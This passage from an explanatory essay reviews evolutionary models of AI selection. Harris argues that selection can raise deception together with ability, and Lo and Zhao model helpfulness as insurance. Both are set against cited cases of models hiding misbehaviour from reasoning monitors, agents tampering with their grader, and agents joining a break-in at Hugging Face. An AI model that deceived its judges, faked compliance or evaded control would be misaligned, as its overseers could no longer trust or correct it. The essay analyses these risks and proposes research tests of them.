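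Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which then produces only exact copies. He calls the second condition η-locking, after the Greek letter he uses for the minimum chance.

For example, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 10 and the minimum chance of a locked copy is 10 per cent. Once a program with a fitness of 10 appears, its locked copies multiply tenfold in every generation. The unlocked programs can multiply at most ninefold, because at least a tenth of their successors are locked. Locked lines with a lower fitness also fall behind, so copies of the best program eventually take over.

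Average fitness can keep swinging up and down even if every program has some chance of designing a successor as good as itself. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking can't prevent failures from repeatedly making up a large share of the population. Zhang and colleagues' archive has some of the same effect as locking, because a bad change can't destroy the good agent it came from.

High fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to the right systems. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who judge it, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. If ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, a population can reach the highest possible fitness, 13, only if both are at their maximum. Under the locking conditions, selection therefore increases deception along with ability, even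 if no program is trying to deceive anyone.

The result depends on deception raising a program's fitness. If developers caught deceptive programs often enough, deception would lower fitness instead, and by the same mathematics selection would favour honesty. Ability and deception may not be independent, since a more capable system could also be better at deceiving.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by fooling human judges, though they could still exploit flaws in the tests. Pelleriti and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they rescored evolved programs on hidden tests from programming contests. Two of the four systems had fitted their programs too closely to the visible tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems.

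### Lo and Zhao's model of people and AI

Harris's model leaves out how AI affects the people who allocate the computing. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model both people and AI. Their unit is the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model, and copies that share a way of behaving form a lineage. In each generation, a copy can either serve people or use all its resources to make more copies. Lo and Zhao call a copy's behaviour aligned if it serves people, whatever the copy's goals.

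The model rests on three main assumptions:

- Serving people uses up resources that could have gone into more copies.
- Copies share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once.
- After a failure people help to restore copies, and they favour those that have served them.

Under these assumptions, selection can favour helping people because helping works like insurance. Suppose a failure happens in 2 per cent of generations and helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources. If people restore only helpful copies, and copies can't recover by themselves, a lineage that never helps will disappear at the first failure, while one that always helps loses 10 per cent of its growth in every generation without a failure. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run helps 20 per cent of the time.

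When people offer help only after failures, Lo and Zhao's formula for this best share is:

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a failure, *c* is the cost of helping, and *s*, which must be above one half, is how accurately people direct their support to helpful copies. The last quantity, *a*, is the AI's own ability to recover divided by the recovery that people can provide. A result below zero means that selection favours no help at all, and a result above one means that it favours helping all the time. With a failure rate of 2 per cent and a cost of 10 per cent, the formula gives:

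| Accuracy of human support | AI's own recovery, relative to human help | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% |

Small errors by people, or a little independence on the AI's part, are enough to remove the incentive.

Rewards in ordinary times are much more effective than help after failures. If people can tell helpful copies from self-directed ones with 95 per cent accuracy, and give each copy they choose extra resources worth 12 per cent of its normal output, a helpful copy receives on average 10.8 percentage points more than a self-directed one. This is more than the 10 per cent it loses by helping, so selection favours helping all the time. Paying customers already provide rewards of this kind, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view of the market if customers can tell which systems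 really serve them.

Lo and Zhao describe several ways in which the incentive could disappear. AI lineages could develop ways to recover without people, and once this protects them using fewer resources than helping people does, selection favours giving up helpful behaviour completely. A growing AI population could also spread limited human help too thinly. People could stop checking which systems deserve support, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits.

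Even if some helpful behaviour survives, there may be too little of it to prevent human extinction. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms human population growth, and that the harm increases as AI becomes more common relative to people. Humanity can then die out while AI systems still help part of the time. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures, helpful behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs. But if AI depends entirely on people to recover from failures, it can't drive the human population to zero, because the AI population collapses as people become scarce.

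Punishing bad behaviour works only within limits. Lo and Zhao give an example in which people misjudge 10 per cent of copies. Serving people takes 10 per cent of a copy's resources, faking good behaviour takes 15 per cent and escaping human control takes 20 per cent. Real compliance is the best strategy only if penalties remove between about 12 and 56 per cent of a copy's offspring. Below that range, open selfishness does best. Above it, faking does best, because honest copies suffer heavily whenever people misjudge them.

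AI systems have already faked good behaviour and evaded controls. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which reasoning models that were punished for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning learned to hide it. They also describe a 2026 test at OpenAI with roughly 1,200 AI agents. The agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases show that models can behave this way, but they don't show that competition between lineages caused the behaviour.

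### What the models leave out and how to test them

Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems, strategy and the merging of designs. But developers constantly borrow from one another, which is one reason Boudry and Friederich call AI development less Darwinian. If every company can copy a rival's useful features without the harmful ones, the harmful ones need not spread with them.

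Lo and Zhao assume that copies in a lineage choose their actions independently, and they leave out the companies that stand between AI systems and the public. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the real values of their main quantities. Their percentages therefore show how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

A bigger problem with applying Lo and Zhao's model to the near future is that selection in it is slow. In their three examples of the period after human control ends, a lineage's behaviour changes only through differences in growth. The AI population typically takes 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to its final mix. Lo and Zhao equate this with 12 to 45 human generations, which is at least 300 years. Developers change how their models behave within months, so for now their decisions matter far more than this competition. Selection could work faster if AI systems designed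 very different successors, as in Harris's model.

Records of which models succeed could help settle the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics. Researchers could run independent tests of deception and power-seeking on successive generations of models, then compare those that gained users with those that lost them. They would have to compare models of similar ability, since customers prefer capable models anyway. A consistent advantage for the more deceptive models would support Hendrycks, while one for honest models would support Boudry and Friederich.

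Researchers could test Harris's claim about deception more directly by starting two populations of self-modifying agents from the same program. People would choose the survivors in one population, and automatic tests would determine them in the other. If Harris is right, attempts to mislead human judges should become more common in the first population but give agents no advantage in the second.

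Lo and Zhao's account of insurance depends on what people do after something goes wrong. Records of outages and withdrawn models could show whether companies bring back the systems that served people best, and how often they misjudge which ones did. If companies restore whichever model is cheapest to run, being helpful does not protect a system from failures, and any incentive to be helpful has to come from ordinary rewards.
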